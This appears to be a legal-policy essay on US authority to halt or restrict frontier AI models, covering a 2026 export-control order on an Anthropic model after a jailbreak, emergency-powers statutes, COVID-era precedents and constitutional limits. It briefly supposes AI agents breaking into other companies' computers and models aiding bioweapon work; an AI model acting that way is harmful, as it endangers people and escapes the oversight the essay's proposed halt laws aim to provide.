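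Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice process that, in their reading, another part of § 4817 requires.

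The first provision does not fit the order well because it concerns a short list of countries, while the letter applied equally to Canadians, Britons and Russians. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual support to a finding that foreign military intelligence might want these models, but it calls a worldwide license requirement on that ground "without precedent". The government could answer that a narrower order would be easy to evade, since a Chinese officer can open an account under a Canadian name. That is a serious practical point, but the same reasoning would justify worldwide controls on almost any online service a spy might find useful.

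### Whether using a model is an export

When someone outside the United States uses a model, the issue is whether the model's answer counts as an export of the model itself. To cover foreigners inside the country, Commerce had to rely on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer who shows restricted chip designs to a Russian colleague in California has legally exported them to Russia.

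Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" because it fits a model's weights well. Sending the weights abroad sends the model itself. But Fable 5's weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled, and its users saw only answers. A control on the weights alone would have affected hardly anyone besides the company's foreign researchers, including people it might have needed to fix the jailbreak. Rozenshtein suggested that some answers could be controlled technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use restricted items such as hacking tools. Under that theory, the government would still have to explain why it cut off every answer, including help with recipes and homework.

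Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. It cites a 2016 rule in which the export agency said that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to technology, is not necessarily a release. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay compares this to distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Distillation is probably Commerce's best argument for treating access as a release, because it transfers some of the model's abilities. But if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

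The agency's own advisory opinions also count against it. Mayer Brown points to opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export controls and were still on the agency's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it. The firm also notes that technology is controlled only when it is required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one.

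Rozenshtein published his view on the morning of June 15, before the text of the letter became public. He warned that the case would be weakest if the order covered all foreign access, which it did, so the two assessments are closer than they look. Commerce could probably restrict the export of a model's weights, but its claim over ordinary users was weak. It might have had a stronger claim under a separate rule, § 744.6, which forbids Americans to "support" foreign military intelligence in certain countries and does not depend on a release. But that rule would have covered only particular dangerous customers.

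The Harvard Law Review essay also mentions a possible defense for Anthropic, an exception for software that its maker has distributed widely. This argument would have been risky. Access does not look like a release because Anthropic keeps the software private and distributes only its answers. The company could not easily claim that it had published Fable 5 to the world while also claiming that its users never received it.

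### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated instead of suing. It had filed confidentially to go public and was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate designation as a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists that case as still open in November. An Anthropic customer, the litigation software startup Legion LegalTech, sued over the order in federal court in Washington on June 23 (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada.

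Legion LegalTech asked the court to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the complaint accused the government of exceeding its powers under export and emergency-powers law. The suit was harder to bring than most challenges to federal agencies because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets judges ask whether an agency had good reasons. Legion's better option was to argue that Commerce had no authority over remote access at all, since courts are more willing to hear a claim that an official acted entirely outside the statute.

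Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, before any court had ruled. Judges usually dismiss a case once the challenged action has ended, but they sometimes make an exception when the government stops voluntarily and could start again. Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement, which would have helped Legion argue for that exception. Still, the order lasted only eighteen days, too short a time for a lawsuit to be much of a check on it.

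### Foreign commerce and the emergency economic powers

If the danger came from a training run by an American company, on its own chips in Texas and with no foreign customers, export law could stop the company from giving its foreign researchers access to the weights. That would hurt the company, but it could carry on with citizens and permanent residents. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a LawAI memorandum, surveyed the general statutes that a president might use instead. Its short answer on whether they could support a comprehensive AI oversight system was "no". The memorandum also discusses the Defense Production Act, which presidents have generally used to speed up production.

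According to the memorandum, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 was the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 national emergencies that presidents had declared since 1976. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, the Act allows the government to investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

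The Act could therefore reach a lot of the AI business. A president could make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. The Act might also cover a foreign company that rents American chips to train a model. The Biden administration relied on the Act in 2024 when it proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report training runs that could produce a model useful for cyberattacks.

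The training run in Texas is much harder to reach because both the danger and the company are American. Government lawyers might look for a foreign interest among the developer's shareholders or suppliers. Most large companies have foreign shareholders and suppliers, so this reading would turn a law about foreign threats into a general power over American industry.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to put tariffs on them. The Act lists many things a president may do, and tariffs are not among them. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine. A halt order would be easier to defend in one respect, since the Act expressly allows the president to prohibit transactions. But the ruling makes judges less likely to read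 the words about foreign interests broadly enough to cover a domestic laboratory.

The Act also exempts "informational materials", so that presidents cannot use sanctions to stop the flow of books, films and news. Fable's answers might well qualify, as Legion argued in its complaint. It is unsettled whether weights qualify. They are information in a sense, but no human can read them, and their function is to make a computer do something. The exemption would matter more for an order cutting off foreign users than for one stopping a training run, because training does not involve sending anything to anyone.

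### Wartime control of communications

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 sounds more promising because it lets the president close facilities outright. Under subsection (c), in a war or other national emergency, the president may shut or take over radio stations and any device that emits radio waves within a wide band of frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added the navigation clause in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers would find American cities by their radio signals.

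Computers emit radio waves, so a lawyer could argue that a data center is full of such devices. The LawAI memorandum describes this argument but concludes that using the law this way would be unprecedented and that courts might well reject it. The main problem is the navigation test. No pilot could steer by the faint emissions of a server rack, and the argument that the AI running on it could help someone navigate goes well beyond what Congress intended.

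Subsection (d) covers facilities for wire communication, which could plausibly include the cables connecting a data center to the internet. The president can use it only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Closing those connections would cut off a model's users and might contain agents that were attacking other computers. It would not necessarily stop training, because the chips in a single data center can keep working without an outside connection. Only a training run spread over several sites would depend on the cables.

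### Presidential power without a statute

A president might also claim that the Constitution gives them the authority. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to close them and he believed the army would run short of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure six to three within two months, and the government gave the mills back.

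Courts still use the framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the extent of that power depends largely on events. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

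An order to stop training an AI model would probably fall in the twilight zone today. Congress has not forbidden it, and pending bills do not count as a decision either way. The president would have the strongest case if a model were already attacking hospitals or power stations, because courts have long accepted that a president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. Stopping a training run because of what the finished model might do is much closer to Truman's argument for seizing the steel mills, which used a forecast of harm to justify taking control of private businesses. The FRONTIER Act would weaken the president's position further, since a president who bypassed its halt procedure would be acting against the expressed will of Congress, as Truman was.

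## How pandemic emergency laws performed during COVID-19

The officials who stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026 had to adapt a law about exports. When COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, by contrast, Congress and every state had already passed emergency laws, many of them written with epidemics in mind. Nearly every official who held power under these laws used it within weeks, which makes the pandemic the largest recent test of standby powers.

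### The powers in place before 2020

The main federal trigger is section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Public health emergencies*, the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) may determine that a disease "presents a public health emergency" after consulting health officials as necessary. The Secretary can then make grants, sign contracts and fund investigations, and must notify Congress within 48 hours (U.S. Code, 2010). *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act* (Lewis and Adkins) treats section 319 as one of three separate federal frameworks, alongside the president's national emergencies and the disaster declarations that release federal aid. Section 319 mostly provides money and relaxes rules, and it does not let anyone close a business or order people to stay at home.

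Section 361 of the same Act is closer to a halt power. It lets federal health officials make rules to stop diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The section authorizes fumigation, pest extermination and "other measures" that officials judge necessary. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) relied on it to stop cruise ships from sailing, require masks on planes and pause many evictions, though the Supreme Court blocked the eviction order.

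US states hold most of the power to order closures. Sunshine, a CDC analyst, explains that some states have a single declaration for every kind of disaster, while others have several that grant different powers (2024). Depending on the state, a governor who declares an emergency may be able to move funds, seize private property, change who can practice medicine and suspend laws that would slow the response.

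After the attacks of September 11, 2001, lawyers at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities drafted a law for states to copy, *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (Center for Law and the Public's Health, 2001). Its trigger requires an imminent threat of illness from a listed cause, such as bioterrorism or a new infectious agent. The threat must also carry a high probability of many deaths, many serious disabilities, or widespread exposure that could harm large numbers of people later.

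The governor decides whether a threat meets this test, normally after consulting health officials but without them if time is short. Officials can then close any facility that they have reasonable cause to believe may endanger public health. The emergency lapses after 30 days unless the governor renews it under the same test. After 60 days, a majority vote in both legislative chambers can override the governor and end it, but only if legislators find that the danger has passed. They cannot end it just because they think the governor is handling it badly.

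The Model Act also includes reporting rules meant to alert officials to emergencies. Doctors must report suspicious illnesses within 24 hours, pharmacists must report unusual jumps in prescriptions, and livestock owners must report sick animals if the disease could cause an emergency.

State legislators disliked the draft at first. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Lawmakers Not Keen on Model Public Health Law* (2001) describes a meeting that December where policymakers from nearly a dozen states reviewed it line by line. The drafters had apparently not consulted them. But by 2006, according to the drafters' count, 38 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws with provisions taken from the Model Act or similar to it. Delaware and South Carolina adopted much of its structure, while other states took only a few provisions. The Network for Public Health Law's *Emergency Declaration Authorities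 Across All States and D.C* (2020) found a specific power to declare a public health emergency in 35 jurisdictions, though not all of these powers came from the Model Act. California, Kansas and Missouri were among the states that relied on general disaster laws instead.

### How quickly officials used them

*Ending of the COVID-19 Related Public and National Health Emergency Declarations* dates the first confirmed American case to January 20, 2020. Eleven days later, HHS Secretary Alex Azar determined that a public health emergency existed.

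The governors started later but then moved almost together. *Emergency powers and the pandemic*, a review by Davis, Dedon and other staff of the CDC and two associations of state officials, lists every governor's first declaration. Washington was the first state to declare an emergency, on February 29. By March 15 all 55 governors of states and territories had done so, the first time they had all declared emergencies over a single event.

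The most useful record of the stay-at-home orders that followed is a dataset that the CDC and the Georgia Tech Research Institute built. In *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders*, Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues collected orders from the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories from March 1 to May 31, 2020, and coded each by whether it was mandatory and whom it covered. Forty-two of these 56 jurisdictions issued a mandatory order, starting with Puerto Rico on March 15 and California on March 19. Eight only advised people to stay at home, and six did neither. *Following the Science* counts only the states and finds that 42 of the 50 governors issued stay-at-home orders within 19 days.

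Moreland and colleagues also used location data from phones and other devices to measure the share of people who stayed within 150 meters of home in the 28 days before and after each order. The typical share rose in almost 98 percent of the counties with mandatory orders. This does not show that the orders caused the change, because in the two weeks after California's order, when alarming news was reaching everyone, people also moved less in places that had no order of their own. The study did not measure infections.

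More than eight weeks passed between the first confirmed case and California's order. Governors could have declared emergencies in early February, so a lack of legal power explains little of that delay. Their main problem was that they did not know clearly how far the virus had spread.

### Whether the capacity was there

That view depended on tests, but KFF's *Stay-At-Home Orders to Fight COVID-19 in the United States* notes that little testing was available when officials around Seattle began advising older and sicker residents on March 4. The CDC had sent test kits to state laboratories a month earlier, but many did not work properly, and fixing the problem took weeks. Protective equipment was also scarce. The federal stockpile held roughly 12 million N95 masks, while HHS estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

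The Model Act anticipated this problem. Its preamble says that preparing for an emergency requires trained workers, efficient data systems and enough laboratory capacity. The Act also tells each governor to appoint a commission, which would have six months to write a plan for supplies, staff and quarantine sites, but requiring a plan for supplies does not fund them. Section 319 has the same weakness at the federal level. It created a Public Health Emergency Fund and authorized "such sums as may be necessary", but Congress still had to appropriate the money and had left the fund nearly empty.

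Emergency powers did create capacity where the obstacle was legal. States needed more people to give vaccinations, so many governors and health officials let dentists, emergency medical technicians and pharmacy technicians do it. Davis and colleagues count at least 19 states that passed laws in 2021 to enlarge the vaccination workforce. Virginia's law covered health workers whose licenses had lapsed up to twenty years earlier, if they had been in good standing. Waivers like these work almost at once, whereas laboratories and factories need months to produce more tests and masks.

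### How the powers ended

The stay-at-home orders were severe but mostly short. Moreland and colleagues report that by the end of May 2020, 22 jurisdictions had replaced their mandatory orders with advice, 11 had withdrawn them or let them expire, and one state's supreme court had struck its order down. The other eight kept mandatory orders for at least some residents into June.

The emergency declarations lasted much longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* explains that a section 319 declaration expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. Azar and his successor, Xavier Becerra, renewed the declaration thirteen times. Becerra (2023) signed the last renewal on February 9, 2023. HHS's *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* records that the Secretary gave governors 90 days' notice before the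 emergency expired on May 11, more than three years after it began.

The 90-day limit was a weak check because the statute allows renewal on "the same or additional facts", so Azar and Becerra never had to show anything new. They also had legitimate reasons to renew, since many useful measures depended on the emergency. The Network for Public Health Law's *COVID-19 National Public Health Emergency Termination* (2023) mentions changes to Medicare, Medicaid and private health insurance, and warns that some protections would end abruptly. The thirteen renewals are therefore poor evidence of abuse, but they do show that people come to rely on emergency measures, which makes the emergency harder to end.

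Before the pandemic, most states required emergency declarations to be renewed every 30 or 60 days. Davis and colleagues found that at least 41 states and territories gave the legislature some role, usually the power to end an emergency. At least eight states and two territories gave legislators a larger role, for instance by requiring them to take part in extending an emergency. According to the State Legislative Leaders Foundation's *Summary of Legislative Roles in Terminating Emergency Declarations*, legislators could end an emergency by joint resolution in Wisconsin but had no such power in Vermont or Virginia.

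A governor can also renew an emergency so often that renewal becomes routine. *Emergency powers, anti‐corruption, and policy failures during the COVID‐19 pandemic* reports that one Puerto Rican governor extended or modified the state of emergency 22 times between March 12 and December 31, 2020, and the next governor did so 24 times. Some of those changes may have loosened restrictions, so the counts are a better measure of how easily the governors could act than of how strict they were.

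In March 2020 the CDC used section 362 of the Public Health Service Act (in Title 42 of the U.S. Code) to let border officers expel migrants without the usual chance to ask for asylum. The CDC announced in April 2022 that the policy was no longer necessary, but lawsuits by states kept it in force until May 11, 2023, nearly 38 months after it began.

American shops and restaurants had reopened long before then. One likely reason is that closures made life harder for voters, who complained to their governors, while expulsions affected foreigners who could not vote. Many supporters of the expulsions also valued them as border control, regardless of their effect on public health.

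### How states curbed the powers afterwards

State legislators soon began limiting emergency health powers. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023), at Temple University, published a dataset of bills about emergency health authority in all 50 states and the District of Columbia between January 1, 2021, and May 20, 2022. Legislators introduced 1,531 bills and enacted 191. Sixty-five of the new laws, in 25 states, limited emergency authority, while 17, in 12 states, strengthened public health. A narrower dataset from the center, which excludes limits on local officials, shows that 21 states restricted the emergency orders of governors or state health officials.

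The pace then slowed. Huang Briggs, Platt and Zellers (2024), in *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority*, covered roughly the next seventeen months and found 12 more laws limiting public health authority and four strengthening it. They work with a coalition that opposes such limits, but anyone can check their count against the published statutes.

Montana's H.B. 230, one of the stricter new laws, ends a governor's emergency after 21 days unless a majority of the members of both chambers vote to extend it. The secretary of state can poll legislators on an extension of up to 45 days, so they do not have to assemble. The Model Act, by contrast, let an emergency continue until legislators voted to stop it.

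Ohio's legislature passed S.B. 22 over the governor's veto. It lets legislators cancel a state health department order about an infectious disease by concurrent resolution, which does not need the governor's signature. After a cancellation, the department may not take the same or a similar action for 60 days. If the disease became much worse a week later, officials would have to find a different measure or ask the legislature to reverse its decision.

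Other states changed what officials have to prove. According to Davis and colleagues, an Arizona agency can no longer revoke a business's license over an outbreak without clear and convincing evidence that the business caused transmission. That standard is very hard to meet for a respiratory virus, because a crowded bar can be dangerous even when nobody can prove who infected whom.

An amended version of the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 195* (2021) barred officials from declaring a second public health emergency over the same event once the first had expired. This was meant to stop a governor from letting an emergency lapse and then declaring it again. The FRONTIER Act's ban on a second provisional order on the same facts would serve a similar purpose for AI.

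The best argument for these limits is that emergency powers should not continue for long without legislative approval. ALEC, an organization that writes model bills for conservative legislators, accepts in its *Statement of Principles to Inform Emergency Management Acts* that governors must sometimes act alone because legislatures cannot respond quickly enough. But it would require legislative approval after 30 to 45 days. The Temple researchers warn that the new limits could prevent a swift and flexible response to the next emergency. This objection is strong against Ohio's 60-day bar and Arizona's standard of proof, which can block an action when officials need it, but weaker against a vote after a month, since the first order has already taken effect by then.

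A draft model law from Saint Louis University is meant to let governors act quickly while making emergency declarations harder to renew. The governor would need a rational basis in the available evidence for each declaration and renewal, and could renew only if the legislature had had an opportunity to be in session.

### What carries over to AI

The pandemic is evidence that officials with a clear standby power will use it quickly once they believe there is an emergency. They took longer to learn of the emergency, and AI incidents can develop much faster than an epidemic. The federal declaration came eleven days after the first known case, a delay that would be far too long if AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers. The Model Act gives doctors 24 hours to report a suspicious illness, while the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident.

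Just as the COVID-19 response required tests and masks, an AI halt would require evaluators who can examine a dangerous model, engineers who can confirm that it has stopped, and a list of the hospitals and utilities that depend on it. The FRONTIER Act appropriates no money for these preparations, so they could go unfunded, as the Public Health Emergency Fund did.

The pandemic is a worse guide to enforcement and politics. Stay-at-home orders bound millions of people for weeks or months and depended on their cooperation, while a halt order would bind a few companies. The June order against Anthropic took effect within hours. Fewer people would have a direct grievance, but customers could lose a tool they use every day, and the companies would be rich and well organized, unlike most of the people who had to stay at home. It's hard to say whether the backlash would be smaller, and the state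 laws are little help in predicting it because they respond to a different kind of burden.

Pandemic closure orders and AI halt orders both depend on disputed forecasts, but pandemic forecasts were easier to check. Officials could count hospital patients every week and compare states that had closed with states that had not. If the government halts an AI model and no disaster follows, supporters will say the halt prevented one, critics will say it was unnecessary, and there may be no comparison to show who is right.

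This makes the rule for renewals more important for AI than it was for COVID-19. Section 319 let two Secretaries keep extending an emergency for three years on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act would require a new finding every 90 days. If the halted model were finished, evaluators could supply the evidence by testing it in isolation. But if officials had stopped a training run because of what the model might become, the ability they feared would not exist yet, and evaluators would have to judge from the unfinished model whether it would ever appear.

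## Court rulings on COVID-era emergency powers

Courts also cut back pandemic powers, in some cases before legislators did. Judges usually accepted that the emergency was real but questioned whether the law officials relied on allowed the particular measure and, in Michigan, whether legislators could grant so much power. An AI company would probably raise both objections to a halt order.

| Measure | Law behind it | Outcome | Time from order to ruling |
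|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on many evictions | "such regulations as in his judgment are necessary" to stop disease spreading between states | Blocked, 6–3 | Nearly 12 months from the first order, 23 days from the last |
| Vaccine-or-test rule for large employers | Emergency standards "necessary to protect employees" from "grave danger" | Blocked, 6–3 | 69 days |
| Vaccine rule for health workers | Conditions "necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients | Allowed, 5–4 | 69 days |
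| New York caps on worship | State emergency law, which was not in dispute | Blocked under the First Amendment, 5–4 | 50 days |
| Michigan governor's emergency orders | "reasonable orders" the governor "considers necessary to protect life and property" | Law struck down, 4–3 | Nearly 7 months |
| Wisconsin stay-at-home order | "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases" | Mostly struck down, 4–3 | 27 days |

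### The federal mandates

In March 2020 Congress barred evictions from federally supported housing for 120 days. It let the ban expire in July, and in September the CDC imposed a broader one under section 361 of the Public Health Service Act. The agency reasoned that some evicted tenants would move to other states and carry the virus with them.

In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this use of section 361. The majority thought the "other measures" it allows had to resemble the ones it lists, such as fumigation and destroying infected animals, which attack the disease directly. The majority also objected to the scale of the ban, which affected between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, and noted that the government could identify no limit on the CDC's power except that the agency had to consider a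 measure necessary. It asked whether the CDC could also order companies to provide free high-speed internet for remote work. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that section 361 already allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more, and that Congress had itself extended the CDC's ban for a month.

A district court found the CDC's eviction ban unlawful in May 2021 but left it in force during the appeal. That summer the Supreme Court also let it continue, with Justice Brett Kavanaugh casting the deciding vote. He thought the CDC had exceeded its authority, but the ban was due to end within weeks and he wanted to allow time to distribute rent aid. The CDC reimposed the ban three days after it expired, and this time the Court blocked it. A halt order that lasts only a few weeks might survive in the same way, even if most judges think it unlawful.

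The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had something closer to a standby power. It can issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately if employees face grave danger from harmful substances or "new hazards". In November 2021 it told employers with at least 100 workers to require either vaccination or weekly tests and masks. The rule covered some 84 million people. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked the rule. The majority reasoned that OSHA may regulate only the dangers of work, and people could catch COVID-19 almost anywhere. It said OSHA could lawfully have issued a rule for virus researchers or unusually crowded workplaces. The three dissenters thought a deadly virus spreading through workplaces was plainly a new hazard. OSHA had used this power only nine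 times before, and of the six emergency standards challenged in court, only one survived in full.

In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a vaccine mandate for staff at facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older, disabled and poorer Americans. The wording of the statute behind the mandate was hardly more precise than section 361's, but HHS had long used it to require infection control, and health workers commonly need vaccinations for other diseases. The mandate went further than earlier conditions but was recognizably part of the department's job. This suggests that a broad phrase can support a large measure if the agency has used it for similar things before.

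Only Kavanaugh and Chief Justice John Roberts were in the majority in both vaccine cases. The other seven justices voted to allow both mandates or to block both, so the distinction depended on two votes. A future Court might draw it differently.

### The state cases

Wisconsin law ends a governor's emergency after 60 days unless legislators extend it, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch*. As that limit approached, the state's top health official, Andrea Palm, issued a stay-at-home order under a separate public health law. The legislature challenged the order directly in the Wisconsin Supreme Court. In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020), the majority held that the order was a "rule" because it applied to everyone in the state, and that Palm had skipped the procedure for emergency rules. That procedure takes at least about two weeks, according to Henning and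 Grosz's (2020) summary for legislators, *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*. The majority also held that the order went beyond the health law, but it left in place school closures, which that law expressly allows. Justice Brian Hagedorn, a conservative who dissented, wrote that legislators might have "buyer's remorse" over the law's breadth but that judges had to apply it anyway, according to WisPolitics' *State Supreme Court strikes down Evers stay at home order*.

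Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, relied on two laws for her COVID-19 orders. A 1976 act limited an emergency to 28 days unless legislators extended it, and they extended this one only to April 30, 2020. That day, Whitmer ended the emergency and declared it again. She also invoked a 1945 act, passed after riots in Detroit, that had no time limit. The Michigan Supreme Court held unanimously in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020) that she could not restart the 28 days by declaring the same emergency again. A majority also struck down the 1945 act because it let a governor do anything "reasonable" and "necessary" until the governor decided that the emergency was over.

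The plaintiffs argued that a crisis lasting six months was no longer an emergency. The majority disagreed and compared the crisis to a fire that has burned for months but still needs putting out. The ruling is a good reason to put an expiry date in a halt law, since judges may not infer one from the word "emergency".

The Michigan Supreme Court also explained how legislators can keep control without violating the separation of powers. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court barred Congress from letting a single chamber cancel an executive decision, but legislators may grant a power that expires after a fixed time, as Michigan's legislature did in 1976 and as the FRONTIER Act would do for AI.

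### Whether deference fades with time

In May 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 not to block California's limits on church attendance. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials needed broad latitude while the facts were uncertain and changing. Six months later, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Court blocked New York's caps of 10 or 25 worshippers in areas with outbreaks, because many nearby businesses faced no cap. The majority acknowledged that judges are not public health experts but held that the Constitution still applied in a pandemic. New York had already relaxed the caps for these congregations, but the Court ruled anyway because the state could reimpose them.

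Time probably played some part in this change, since by November officials knew more about the virus and had had months to write narrower rules. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett had also replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and that one vote was enough to reverse the result. So the two rulings are weak evidence that courts defer less as an emergency goes on. Justice Neil Gorsuch later argued in the U.S. Supreme Court's OSHA case that deference should not depend on the emergency at all, because "declarations of emergencies would never end" if judges enforced the separation of powers only in calm times.

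### Major questions and nondelegation

Under the major questions doctrine, agencies need clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. Gorsuch described the doctrine as a guard against accidental delegation, in which an agency uses a vague phrase in an old law to take on a job Congress never meant to give it. In the COVID cases, the warning signs were the number of people affected, the lack of any similar earlier use of the power, the distance from the agency's normal work, and Congress's failure to adopt the measure itself. Critics, including the dissenters in the OSHA case, object that judges are adding a limit that Congress did not write.

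*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes two later Supreme Court rulings that limit agencies' power and would affect AI regulation. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the major questions doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it held that judges must interpret statutes themselves and need not accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear one.

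The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand that power to someone else. Since 1928, the federal test has been whether Congress gave the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. Most laws pass easily. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes on this ground only in 1935, and in 2025 it upheld a program that lets regulators raise money for phone and internet access. Michigan's Supreme Court applied a stricter test under the state constitution, requiring more precise standards for broader and longer-lasting powers. Chief Justice Bridget McCormack argued in dissent that the 1945 act was as precise as a law about unforeseen emergencies could be.

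Clear wording removes a major-questions problem but not necessarily a nondelegation problem. If Congress let the Secretary of Commerce "halt any AI model whenever necessary", it would clearly mean to grant the power, but the law would still have the flaw that Michigan's judges found in the 1945 act.

### A halt order under an old law

Suppose tests showed that an unfinished model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and HHS used section 361 to stop its training. The order might well prevent an epidemic, but the model could lead to infections only if someone got access to it, decided to use it this way and succeeded. That is an even less direct route to infection than an eviction. Section 361 also dates from 1944, and HHS has never used it to regulate software. Given the eviction ruling, I expect a court would block the order.

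Mark and Scher are similarly pessimistic about the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to restrict them. They have "no doubt" that a licensing system for AI would raise a major question, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. A single halt order is narrower than a licensing system, so the government could argue that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply. That argument would be more convincing for one training run than for a finished model with hundreds of millions of users.

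The government may also face less difficulty in court than the COVID rulings suggest. Most of those rulings concerned mandates on millions of ordinary people, not orders to a few companies. Judges also tend to defer more to the government on national security. Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in that area, although three justices applied it to emergency tariffs the next year in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The COVID cases offer no guidance on how judges would treat classified evidence that a model is dangerous.

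### What a clear authorization would contain

A short clause could deal with most of these problems:

> If the Secretary of Commerce finds in writing that an AI model presents an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people, the Secretary may order its developer to suspend training, internal use or release of the model for up to 45 days. The Secretary may renew the order only on a new finding based on current evidence.

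The clause names training, internal use and release, so the Secretary would not have to rely on a phrase like "other measures" to cover them. The casualty threshold and time limit restrict the power in ways that Michigan's 1945 act did not. The FRONTIER Act already contains most of these provisions. The Kill Switch draft does not name training, so a Secretary would need judges to infer that power, just as the CDC needed them to infer a power to ban evictions.

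Congress should also decide whether an order must go through rulemaking. Even Wisconsin's definition of a rule excludes orders addressed to specifically named persons, so an order to one developer would be fairly safe. A pause on all large training runs would look much more like a rule. Mark and Scher calculate that a major federal rule can need two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with one or two months of public comment between them. Agencies can skip the comment period for "good cause", and in the health-worker case the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that justification even though HHS had taken two months to write the rule. But an exemption in the statute would be safer than arguing about good cause during an emergency.

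A clear statute would leave judges to check the Secretary's evidence. That review was quite lenient in the health-worker case, where the majority asked only whether HHS had acted within a "zone of reasonableness".

### The First Amendment objection

Congress cannot cure a free-speech violation by writing a clearer statute. A developer could argue that a halt order is a prior restraint, a government order that forbids expression in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Judges presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test associated with that case requires the government to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

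This argument works only if a model, or what people do with it, counts as expression. Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organizations, think courts would probably protect training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable code and use them to exchange ideas. They think weights are probably unprotected, since nobody reads them to learn what someone thinks. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s dispute over a license to publish an encryption program, which left no binding precedent. The courts sided with the programmer on source code, which people can read, but did not extend that protection to object code.

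One counterargument is that separating a language model's working parts from its expressive ones makes little sense, because its function is to produce language. Another is that it may not matter whether the weights count as speech. Mark and Scher themselves expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, as an amplified form of those people's own speech, and the First Amendment also protects people who want to read it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper because it burdened the press, even though ink and paper are not speech.

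The government would reply that its order targeted a dangerous system, not the opinions the system produced. If judges agreed, they would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial connection to an important public interest. But if officials halted a model because it explains how to make a bioweapon, the danger would lie in the content of its answers. Judges might then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored order.

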